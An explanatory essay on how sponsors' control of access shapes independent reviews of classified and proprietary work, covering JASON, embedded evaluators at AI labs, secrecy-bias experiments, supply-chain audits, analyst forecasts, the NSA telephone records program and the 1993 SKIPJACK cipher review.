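# Access and independence in reviews of classified and proprietary programs

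## Why reviewers of secret work depend on those they review

An independent review is an examination of a program by people who neither built it nor run it. Governments commission such reviews of weapons and intelligence programs, and frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have recently begun to let outsiders review their unpublished work. Unlike critics of a published paper, who need nobody's permission to read it, reviewers of a secret program see only what the sponsor (the agency or company that runs the program) agrees to show them.

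JASON is a panel of scientists with security clearances that advises US agencies on technical questions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it insists on selecting its own members, unlike many government advisory panels, which keeps an administration from filling it with political allies. Agencies classify or otherwise restrict most of its reports. In 2019 Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, abruptly refused to renew his office's support for the panel. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, took it over temporarily, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep using it. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in the next budget, and the House of Representatives added $3 million for its overhead.

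In October 2026 six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had office space at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They had company hardware and could use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, and Anthropic chose METR for the job.

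### How a sponsor opens and closes the door

Griffin's refusal ended the whole relationship, but most control over reviewers is more limited. Under the US executive order *Access to Classified Information*, an agency may show a person classified information only if that person has been officially found eligible, has a demonstrated need-to-know, and has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

The finding of eligibility is usually called a security clearance. Investigators look into the person's background, and the head of the agency or a designated official decides whether the result is favorable. A clearance covers information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret, but doesn't entitle its holder to any particular document. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds a document must also judge that the reviewer needs it for the task, and this judgment is repeated for each new file or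 briefing. The nondisclosure agreement is a contract with the government that still binds people after their access ends. The government can sue or discipline someone who breaks it.

Special access programs restrict particular information more tightly than its classification level alone would, so a reviewer with a Top Secret clearance may still know nothing about one until its managers let them in. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out the classification system, provides for these programs. Overseers cannot ask for files from a program they have never heard of, and Congress has tried to address this by requiring 30 days' notice before the executive branch sets up a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) records that President Trump objected to the 2017 version of that requirement when he signed it,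 in language nearly identical to that of earlier signing statements.

A government sponsor can influence a review at many points. It decides whether to invite one at all, and its officials can find a proposed member ineligible. During the review, they can rule that a file falls outside the task or keep the reviewers out of a special access program. Afterward, the sponsor can decline to ask the same people back. Reviewers also need permission to take classified information out of the agency's buildings, as does everyone else, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the 2009 order. The same summary lists the people for whom an agency can waive need-to-know: former presidents and vice presidents, historical researchers, and former policy officials whom a president or vice president appointed. A historian of an old weapons program may therefore get a waiver that a technical reviewer of a current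 one cannot.

Frontier labs have no clearance system of this kind, but they use contracts to similar effect. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends what amounts to a need-to-know rule, under which assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary." It also recommends protecting training data and model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and expects assessors to follow confidentiality agreements and strict data handling rules.

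The terms that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed with four outside assessors in November 2026 show how much control a sponsor can keep over a review. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which staff the team speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, so its verdict deserves some caution, but it took several of these terms from the assessors' own announcements. One assessor, Apollo Research, announced that OpenAI could withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Another, Transluce, has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) was friendlier, calling the assessors credible and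 welcoming the assessments, but it too judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

Reviewers also restrict what they themselves say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename, even in conversations where both parties know which company made it. METR tells its staff to base any comment on a lab only on public information and, outside official communication, to avoid saying, for example, that no lab has anything close to a given capability. A reviewer who has learned something alarming therefore has few ways to pass it on apart from the agreed report.

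Anthropic has compared its arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, though Clubic notes that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them.

### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer's independence has several parts, though people tend to treat it as a single property. IEEE 1012, the engineering professional body's standard for checking systems, software and hardware (IEEE, 2025), divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from a study of the Space Shuttle's software, explains what each part requires.

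- **Technical independence:** the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test any shared tools for faults that could mask errors.
- **Managerial independence:** the reviewers belong to an organization outside the program. They decide what to examine, by what methods, on what schedule, and which problems to pursue.
- **Financial independence:** someone outside the program controls the review's budget, so the program's managers cannot starve the review by diverting its funds.

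These parts suit a reviewer who reports to a customer, and the customer usually wants to hear the bad news. A review meant to inform a legislature or the public also needs editorial independence, which means that only the reviewers can change, block or approve the text.

A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not in another. At the time of the Shuttle study, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the center's director, which made it managerially independent of the Shuttle program, but the Shuttle Program Office provided part of its money for this work. JASON picks its own members but does not decide who may read most of its reports. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied it with access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). Two reviewers of the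 same company can also differ in their independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas METR's embedded team can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute in public.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can meet the equity requirement by selling its shares, but it is harder to see how a team that works on Anthropic's hardware and inside its systems could avoid depending on the company operationally.

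Secrecy alone does not rule out the three kinds of independence used in engineering. For its Trident submarine program, the US Navy had one of its laboratories write the software and another check it, and the National Academies counted this as independence of all three kinds. The checkers did not answer to the developers or draw on their budget.

The National Academies put embedded verification at the other extreme. In this arrangement, the checkers are on the developer's own staff and report to the same level of management as the developers. Such a team has none of the three parts, and it risks "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions." The embedded evaluators at AI labs are embedded in a different sense, because they have a different employer. But they share offices and daily contact with the people whose work they judge, which can create peer pressure no matter who pays their salaries.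 However, the Air Force told the National Academies that the farther reviewers were from the development team, the longer their findings took to reach it.

### Seeing a flaw and reporting it

Access, then, can help reviewers find flaws and also make them less willing to report them. A simple product captures the trade-off:

*chance of a flaw being reported = chance of seeing it × chance of reporting it once seen*

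In an example with invented numbers, an outside reviewer works from public documents and the finished product, sees 20% of the flaws, and reports 95% of those, or 19% of the total. An inside reviewer has a desk in the building and sees 80% of the flaws but, out of friendliness or worry about next year's access, reports only half of those, or 40% of the total. The insider therefore reports more than twice as many flaws as the outsider. Because the insider sees four times as many flaws, they would still report more than the outsider at any reporting rate above about 24%, a quarter of the outsider's rate.

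The product also shows which improvements would help most. Making the outsider perfectly candid adds only 0.01 to the 0.19, while raising the outsider's chance of seeing a flaw from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.095. Raising the insider's candor from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.08 and requires no additional documents.

An outsider's chance of seeing a flaw depends on the kind of flaw, though, so a single figure for all of them is misleading. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An outsider's chance of seeing such flaws may be close to zero, in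 which case candor makes no difference. Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had a stake in the conclusion. Its argument still seems right, at least about the limits of testing a finished model.

The two factors also depend on each other, because the sponsor influences both. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic supplied all of the nonpublic evidence, which consisted of existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A sponsor that supplies the evidence determines how likely reviewers are to see a flaw, and because it can stop supplying evidence, it also has some influence over how likely they are to report one.

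The product counts a flaw as reported even if only the sponsor receives the report, as may happen with a classified JASON study. That can be enough if the sponsor wants to fix the problem, but it doesn't help a legislator deciding whether to fund the program, or anyone else who isn't cleared to read the report.

The other omission is the false reassurance that a clean report can give. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a program has some particular serious flaw, and neither of the hypothetical reviewers ever raises a false alarm. A clean report should lower the reader's estimate to about 45 percent if it comes from the outsider and about 38 percent if it comes from the insider. But a reader who has heard how much the insider could see, and assumes that the insider would have reported any flaw, will arrive at about 17 percent, less than half the correct figure. The same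 assumption about the outsider changes the estimate by less than one percentage point. In this example the insider finds more, but the insider's clean report is also easier to misread.

### Legitimate reasons to restrict access

Sponsors can have legitimate security reasons for limiting access. The 2009 executive order states that the American people should know what their government does, but that national defense requires keeping certain information confidential. Each additional person who knows a secret could leak it or have it stolen from them. METR accepts that this risk applies to its own people, and describes its rules on who knows what partly as a defense against insiders.

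Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything that bears on safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It also worries about leaks to rivals. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team works under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that labs have considered going further, such as by having their own employees watch embedded teams at work.

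The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In November 2026 METR published a review which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could also give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the first serves Anthropic while the second serves everyone. An outside reader cannot tell how much weight each deserves without seeing the redacted passages.

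## How dependence on access changes what reviewers report

Some reviewers deliberately leave flaws out of a report to protect their influence with the sponsor. Others do so unintentionally, because they give secret information more credit than it deserves, grow so familiar with the people and routines under review that they stop seeing problems, or lean toward the sponsor's view without noticing. All four mechanisms lead to deference, which means giving the sponsor's view more weight than the evidence warrants, but they call for different remedies. For example, a guarantee of future access might make a reviewer more willing to report a known flaw, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who never saw the flaw.

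### Staying quiet to stay useful

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968) called this kind of deliberate silence the "effectiveness" trap. He had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and he wanted to explain how able and decent officials had produced a disastrous war. He described an official's effectiveness as a mixture of training, style and connections, and said colleagues would whisper about anyone who seemed to be losing it. Officials therefore gave way on the current issue so that others would listen to them on later ones. The same reasoning kept them from resigning, since someone who has left can't prevent even a few bad decisions.

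Each of these choices can be sensible on its own. But another issue is always coming, so there is always a reason to wait, and an official can build up influence for years without using any of it.

The administration often made things comfortable for those who did speak up. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. This let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and his colleagues feel they had given him a fair hearing, while the escalation continued. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters, and admitted he had enjoyed it himself when his White House boss called him his "favorite dove." He also conceded that matters might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

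The administration also used its doubters to calm outside critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for a policy he doubted. A sponsor can use an outside review in much the same way. If the sponsor invites criticism, thanks the critics and carries on as before, the review may mainly reassure everyone else.

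Candid reviewers have to fear people besides their sponsors. Thomson wrote that American diplomats in Saigon remembered how Senate committees had pilloried colleagues for the frank reports they had sent from China during the Second World War. That memory discouraged honest reporting on the weakness of the South Vietnamese government. Because the threat came from Congress, no promise from the diplomats' own department could have removed it.

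People with clearances risk their jobs as well as their influence. Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, said in a National Security Archive interview that insiders fear for their careers and for the clearances their jobs depend on. Many have spent a lifetime proving that they can keep secrets, and being trusted becomes part of their identity. *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, an essay on his website, adds that disclosure looks unpatriotic even to insiders who realize that the secret is mainly being kept from Congress, the courts or the public.

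An organization whose whole business is testing a handful of companies' models has more to lose if it is denied access than a professor who advises an agency for a few weeks each summer and has a salary to return to. METR, reporting on OpenAI's agents in 2026, said that concern for its future access had affected its drafting. Such admissions are rare, and self-censorship usually leaves no trace in the finished report, so the evidence for it is mostly recollections like Thomson's. These show that some reviewers censor themselves to protect their access, but they are little help in estimating how many do.

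### Giving secrets too much credit

In late 1968 Daniel Ellsberg was advising Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government for the first time. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reproduces Ellsberg's account, from his memoir *Secrets*, of the warning he gave Kissinger. Ellsberg told him that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above Top Secret. He would feel exhilarated at first, and then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without the hidden material. After about two weeks he would get used to having it and begin to think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that the material was often inaccurate and could mislead him as badly as a newspaper could.

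Ellsberg said that people with clearances find it hard to learn from anyone who lacks them. They listen to an expert and wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Answering that question is so laborious that they give up and stop listening. They also have to lie about what they know, so they come to treat conversations with outsiders as a way to manage impressions.

If Ellsberg's timetable is even roughly right, a newly cleared reviewer could write the whole report during the period of greatest overconfidence, because many reviews take months. Veterans of secret work would be past that stage, but they are also more likely to have friends in the program. Ellsberg based the timetable only on his own observations of himself, his superiors and his colleagues, and he offered it as advice rather than as a finding.

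Psychologists have measured a narrower version of the effect. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments testing whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. In the first, 97 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, played a State Department adviser. Each participant judged whether the United States should support four foreign politicians, based on one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each. Some learned that the unfavorable facts were classified and the favorable ones public, and others learned the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the unfavorable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favorable ones were, a difference of 12 percent of the scale's range. These averages come from *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article that a reader reposted on a web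 forum.

In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute's summary, the State Department's paper wanted the US to intervene to prevent the sale, and the National Security Council's paper opposed intervening. The researchers told each student that one of the two papers had been secret, and varied which one. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports average quality ratings of 7.46 out of 11 for secret information and 6.93 for public information.

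The reposted article gives ratings only for the Security Council's paper: 8 from students who thought it had been secret and 6.89 from those who thought it had always been public. That gap is about twice the average. If the two groups of students were similar in size, these figures imply that the label made almost no difference to ratings of the State Department's paper. In *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, Schneier quotes the researchers' broader summary that most participants found whichever paper had been "classified" more accurate and better reasoned. The effect is probably real, but it may depend a good deal on the document.

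In the third experiment, which moved from information to decisions, participants judged a foreign policy recommendation more favorably when it was based on secret information. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of the information and ratings of the decision. This result may be the most troubling for reviews, because a panel that hears a classified briefing in support of a program could come away thinking better of the program as well as the briefing.

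A comment under Richey's post, signed Dick Heuer (the name of a CIA veteran who wrote a standard book on the psychology of intelligence analysis), argued that preferring secret information is a bias only if that information is less likely to be correct. The blog's owner, Kristan Wheaton, replied that participants had rated the same information differently. Both have a point. The experiments show that the label changed people's judgments, but a label can be evidence of where a claim came from, and people who have found secret reports to be usually better have reason to consider it. Another commenter observed that this rule of thumb fails once officials mark things "secret" out of caution. Reviewers also have less excuse than most readers for relying on the label, because their job is to examine the information itself.

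None of the participants in the first two experiments was recruited for holding a clearance, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for a panel of weapons physicists. Experience with classified material might weaken the effect, as Ellsberg thought it eventually does, or strengthen it. Later work suggests that the public is susceptible. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, in which unattributed statements by officials could raise support for military action by leading people to infer that the policy was succeeding. A sponsor that hints at successes it can't discuss may therefore sway the readers of a review without having to persuade the reviewers.

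### Familiarity, and bias that reviewers do not notice

Familiarity is easier to measure, because inspectors sometimes return to a place they have inspected before. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company conducted the audits between 2004 and 2009 for international brands, to check whether their suppliers obeyed rules on child labor, wages, working hours and safety. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer, or about 6.2. When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, teams reported 8 percent fewer, or about 5.9. An experiment by Duflo and colleagues also suggests that auditors report fewer violations when the company being audited pays them.

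The researchers allowed for the possibility that factories might have fixed their problems by the time an auditor returned. They compared each factory with itself and adjusted for whether the audit was its second, third or later one. They also learned from interviews that the company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it is unlikely to have sent familiar auditors to factories when they had the fewest problems.

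The reason returning auditors report less is not as clear. They may focus on the areas where they found problems last time and overlook new ones, which psychologists call bounded awareness. They may have come to like the managers or, in the worst cases, taken bribes from them. The researchers say their data cannot separate these explanations. The true number of violations in each factory is also unknown, so some of the unreported violations may be minor ones that a more knowledgeable auditor chose to ignore.

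A 4 percent loss is small. It is 0.3 of a violation per audit, about the gain associated with two extra training courses for the team's best-trained member. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams, and those gaps, 6 and 7 percent, were also larger. In the hypothetical example where the inside reviewer saw four times as many flaws as the outside one, a loss of this size would hardly matter.

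This result is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. A factory auditor visits briefly, whereas an embedded evaluator may share an office with the developers for months. The study also counts all violations equally, so a locked emergency exit adds no more to the total than an inadequate first-aid kit. Whether 4 percent is tolerable therefore depends on which violations it includes. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labor standard, and within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

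The fourth mechanism is harder to catch because the people affected believe what they report, whereas familiar auditors may know that they are going easy on someone. Thomson described experiencing it himself. In January 1965 he told one of the highest figures in the administration that he was worried about plans for air strikes on North Vietnam. The man told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would come to power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave before the strikes could begin. After the strikes had begun, Thomson and many of his colleagues kept going because they believed there would be a peace conference within six months, reasoning that the war "simply can't go on."

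The reviewers in these stories all said what they thought. A reviewer who likes the staff and hopes the program is safe will tend to interpret ambiguous test results charitably and sincerely believe that interpretation. Asking such a reviewer to declare conflicts of interest, or protecting them against losing access, won't help much.

Sincere bias and calculated bias look alike from the outside. Hong and Kubik, writing about stock analysts, mention a survey in which about 30 investment professionals favored conflicts of interest as the explanation for analysts' excessive optimism, over errors of thinking or a tendency to follow companies one already likes. But this was a small group's opinion of other people's motives. A better test is whether analysts flatter companies less when they can no longer gain from it, as they should if the flattery is calculated.

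### When flattery makes a report more accurate

Stock analysts who forecast companies' earnings are in a similar position to reviewers of secret programs, because the managers they write about know more than anyone else and can choose whom to talk to. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, proposed that analysts accept some optimistic bias in exchange for better access to managers, who prefer optimistic analysts. The bias makes a forecast less accurate, but the information gained through access can improve it by more. In Lim's model, the forecasts with the lowest expected error are therefore somewhat too optimistic, by a predictable amount that varies with the analyst and the company. Individual analysts' forecasts fit these predictions.

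An invented case shows how the trade works. Suppose a reviewer scores the risk of a program on a numerical scale, and let *b* be the number of points by which the report deliberately understates that risk. An unbiased reviewer gets little cooperation, and the missing information produces an average squared error of 4. Each point of flattery brings enough cooperation to remove 2 from that figure, until at *b* = 2 nothing is missing. For any *b* between 0 and 2, then:

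*squared error = b² + (4 − 2b)*

The first term is the damage done by the slant, and the bracket is the damage done by missing information. With no slant, the total is 4. At *b* = 1 it is 1 + 2 = 3, which is the minimum, since the derivative, 2*b* − 2, is zero there. At *b* = 2 the reviewer knows everything, but the total is 4 again because the damage from the slant cancels the gain from the added information. Even a reviewer who cared only about accuracy would therefore slant the report a little in the sponsor's favor.

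A reader who knew that the slant was exactly 1 could add it back and reduce the error further, to 2, half that of the unbiased report. But the same correction would raise the error of an honest report from 4 to 5. So a general suspicion that reviewers go easy on sponsors harms the reviewers who don't, and gives them less reason to stay honest.

Investors can work out an analyst's usual slant, and correct for it, by comparing past forecasts with the earnings that companies announce every quarter. This requires a fairly steady slant, a long record, and numerical forecasts. Reviews of secret programs rarely offer any of these. A panel may report only once, and the true risk may become known only through an accident or never. The slant may also consist of a paragraph that somebody left out, which readers can't correct for because they never saw it.

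Average squared error is also a poor measure for a safety review, because it treats understating a risk as no worse than overstating it. Suppose officials will stop the program if the report puts its risk above 5, and the true risk is 5.5. If errors are normally distributed, the unbiased reviewer's report would wrongly let the program continue about 40 percent of the time. The report with a slant of 1 has a lower average squared error, but it would do so about 64 percent of the time. If the true risk were 4.5, the slanted report would wrongly stop the program about 14 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the unbiased one. People who live near a weapons plant would probably still prefer the unbiased report, though an investor might not.

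In October 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Fair Disclosure took away part of the reward for flattering companies by forbidding them to give important information privately to favored analysts before telling everyone else. Managers like analysts to start with an optimistic forecast and then lower it until the company can beat it, because this sequence ends with good news. *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* (Ke and Yu, 2006) found that, before the rule, analysts who followed this pattern were more accurate than others, and their employers were less likely to fire them.

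Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, found that before the rule, analysts who issued more favorable recommendations later had larger gains in accuracy, relative to their rivals, than analysts who issued less favorable ones. They found no such advantage after the rule. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, found that share prices moved 28 percent less in response to analysts' forecasts and recommendations once the rule was in force. Investors seem to have valued analysts' work partly for the privileged access behind it.

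These results suggest that managers had been rewarding favorable coverage with information, so at least some of the flattery was probably deliberate, though the results don't show how much. The years after 2000 also brought a market crash, a series of accounting scandals and, in 2003, a settlement that made large banks separate their research from their investment banking, any of which could have changed how analysts behaved. The rule also didn't end the advantage of being close to management. Green and colleagues (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, studied later years and found that an analyst's change of recommendation moved the share price more if the analyst's firm had hosted the company at an investor conference.

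### From factories and forecasts to secret programs

These findings are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in secret programs than to its size. A sponsor of secret work can reward a friendly reviewer with information at least as easily as a company can. The sponsor also faces fewer checks, because there may be only one review, with no rival reviewer who got the same briefing to point out what it omits. Dependence on access therefore probably does more damage there than it did among stock analysts.

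Some differences make deference less likely. A brokerage can earn commissions from buyers attracted by optimistic forecasts, while a scientist on an advisory panel has nothing comparable to sell. Some sponsors also want the truth. An agency that will rely on a weapon has a strong reason to hear about its defects, and the brands in the supply-chain study wanted to know about violations because a scandal at a supplier would damage them. Deference is most dangerous where the sponsor wants approval more than information, as when a company is preparing to release a model or an agency is asking Congress to renew a program.

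Fair disclosure rules stopped companies from choosing whom to inform, so there was less to gain by pleasing them. An agency can't publish its secrets, but it can achieve a similar effect by deciding in advance what reviewers will see, so that their access no longer depends on the tone of their questions.

### The NSA's telephone records

Soon after the first news reports of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, the researchers who ran the secrecy experiments drew on their results to warn in The New York Times that people overvalue secret information simply because it is secret. The NSA's collection of telephone records offers a way to test both that claim and the broader one that dependence on access changes what reviewers report, because several bodies with access to classified material examined the program.

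From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on surveillance requests in secret, ordered telephone companies to give the NSA bulk records of their customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorized investigation. The court renewed its orders about every 90 days.

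The court was formally very independent. Its members are federal judges with life tenure, selected by the Chief Justice, and the NSA had no control over their jobs or pay. But they heard only the government's lawyers and relied on the government for the facts. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had for years been comparing incoming records with a list of telephone numbers, most of which did not meet the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton found that the government had repeatedly misdescribed the program to the court. For some months he required case-by-case approval of most searches, though he let the collection continue. The court could act severely once it knew about a violation, but it learned of this one from the government.

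The House and Senate intelligence committees received classified briefings, and Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011. Two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, were unhappy with how the government was using the law. In 2011 Wyden warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how officials had interpreted it. Both senators had access and were willing to criticize, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining their concerns to the public.

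In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, gave journalists many of the agency's documents, and *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders. President Obama appointed a five-member Review Group that August. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), concluded that information from the telephone program had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained it in time with conventional court orders. The group recommended that the government stop storing the records itself.

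The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, was harsher in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). It could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack. Three of the board's five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. The other two disagreed on both points.

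The Snowden leak, rather than independence, may explain why the independent reviewers found what the captured ones had missed. Both critical reports came after the leak, and neither would have taken the form it did without it. The president created the Review Group in response to the uproar. The oversight board had barely begun to function, since the Senate confirmed its first full-time chairman only in May 2013. Once the program was public, reviewers could publish a detailed assessment of it, and criticizing it was much less risky because newspapers and members of Congress were already doing so. The leak also changed the question from whether the court could approve an application to whether the program had ever worked.

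The leak can't fully explain why the older and newer bodies reached different conclusions, because both faced the same news coverage. The surveillance court kept renewing the program after June 2013, and in August it issued its first full written explanation of why the collection was lawful. In October the Senate committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept the program with new restrictions.

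Formal independence doesn't explain the difference very well either. The Review Group was arguably the least independent of the four. The president picked its five members, the intelligence director's office provided its administrative support, and one member, Michael Morell, had just stepped down as deputy director of the CIA. Yet it recommended a major change to the program, while judges who were far better protected by life tenure kept approving it.

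A simpler difference is that the court and the committees had already approved the program, some of them many times, while the two new bodies had not. A judge or committee chair who condemned it in 2013 would have had to say they had been wrong for years. This looks like the case of the returning factory auditor, but with a much larger stake in the earlier result. The difference would also explain why Morell, a former CIA official, could join the criticism, though he was hardly new to the subject and may simply have found the evidence weak.

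Differences in the reviewers' tasks also matter. A court decides whether the law permits something, and it could reasonably have thought that others should judge whether the program was useful. Reasonable people also disagreed about the law. In December 2013 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the program was probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later another in New York ruled that it was lawful. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the oversight board's majority on the meaning of Section 215, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection a few weeks later.

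The case therefore only partly supports the view that dependence on the sponsor softens a review. The court relied on the government for its facts, which delayed the discovery of the violations that came out in 2009. But assessing whether the program was useful seems to have required three conditions that were met together in 2013: someone asked the question, the people answering it had no past approvals to defend, and they were free to publish their answer. With only one program and one leak to examine, it is impossible to tell how much difference any one of these conditions would have made alone.

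## Deciding how much access a review needs

Reviewers should settle their question before they negotiate access, because the question determines what they need to see. The surveillance court, for example, had to decide whether the NSA's telephone program was lawful, so it had little reason to ask for evidence on whether the program worked. Reviewers who negotiate access first are likely to get whatever the sponsor finds easiest to share, and to write their report about that.

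A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Write down a question that has more than one possible answer and covers everything the readers care about.
2. List the evidence that would support each answer, and estimate how long it would take to examine.
3. Ask the sponsor for that evidence and that much time.
4. Record what the sponsor provided, what it refused and why, and which parts of the question this leaves open.

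Reviewers can easily forget to list evidence for both answers. A sponsor that believes in its program will tend to offer whatever convinced its own staff. Reviewers who see only that evidence can confirm that the staff reasoned sensibly, but they will have trouble discovering that the staff were wrong. For example, they can't learn about failed tests from a file that contains only successful ones.

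### The SKIPJACK review

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a system for encrypting telephone calls and other communications. Its Clipper chip used SKIPJACK, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and police with a court order could have the parts combined to decrypt a suspect's calls. Some critics suspected that the cipher also contained a hidden trap door that would let agencies listen without asking for the keys.

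The administration responded by offering outside experts access to the secret design and letting them publish their findings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organized the review, invited 11 people. They had to obtain security clearances and agree not to reveal how the cipher worked. Six declined, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993). The five who accepted came from a national laboratory, a university and three companies. One, David Maher of AT&T, was still working on a telephone device that used the chip.

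The group first met on June 21, 1993, and published its report on July 28. In that time the five members spent six days together and otherwise worked separately as their other commitments allowed. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) wrote in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that the NSA's staff had readily provided everything they requested. The cipher's designer explained every feature and the reasons for it, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how the team had tried to break it.

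The reviewers lacked the time to match the NSA's own evaluation, in which dozens of evaluators had attacked the cipher, many for at least a year. They estimated that an evaluation on that scale would take many person-years, so they concentrated on checking how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of their own.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, ran many of these tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, with programming help from the agency's staff. The tests looked for statistical patterns connecting the scrambled output to the original message or the key, and found none. She also examined the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method that studies how changes in a message affect the output. Another reviewer, Stephen Kent, compared SKIPJACK with the NSA's other classified ciphers, with close help from SKIPJACK's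 designer. The review therefore had little technical independence, because the agency suspected of hiding a trap door had supplied tools and programmers for the search.

The reviewers saw no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by trying every possible key in the next 30 to 40 years, or that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it. They also judged that its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret, although they thought the design had to stay secret for the sake of law enforcement and national security.

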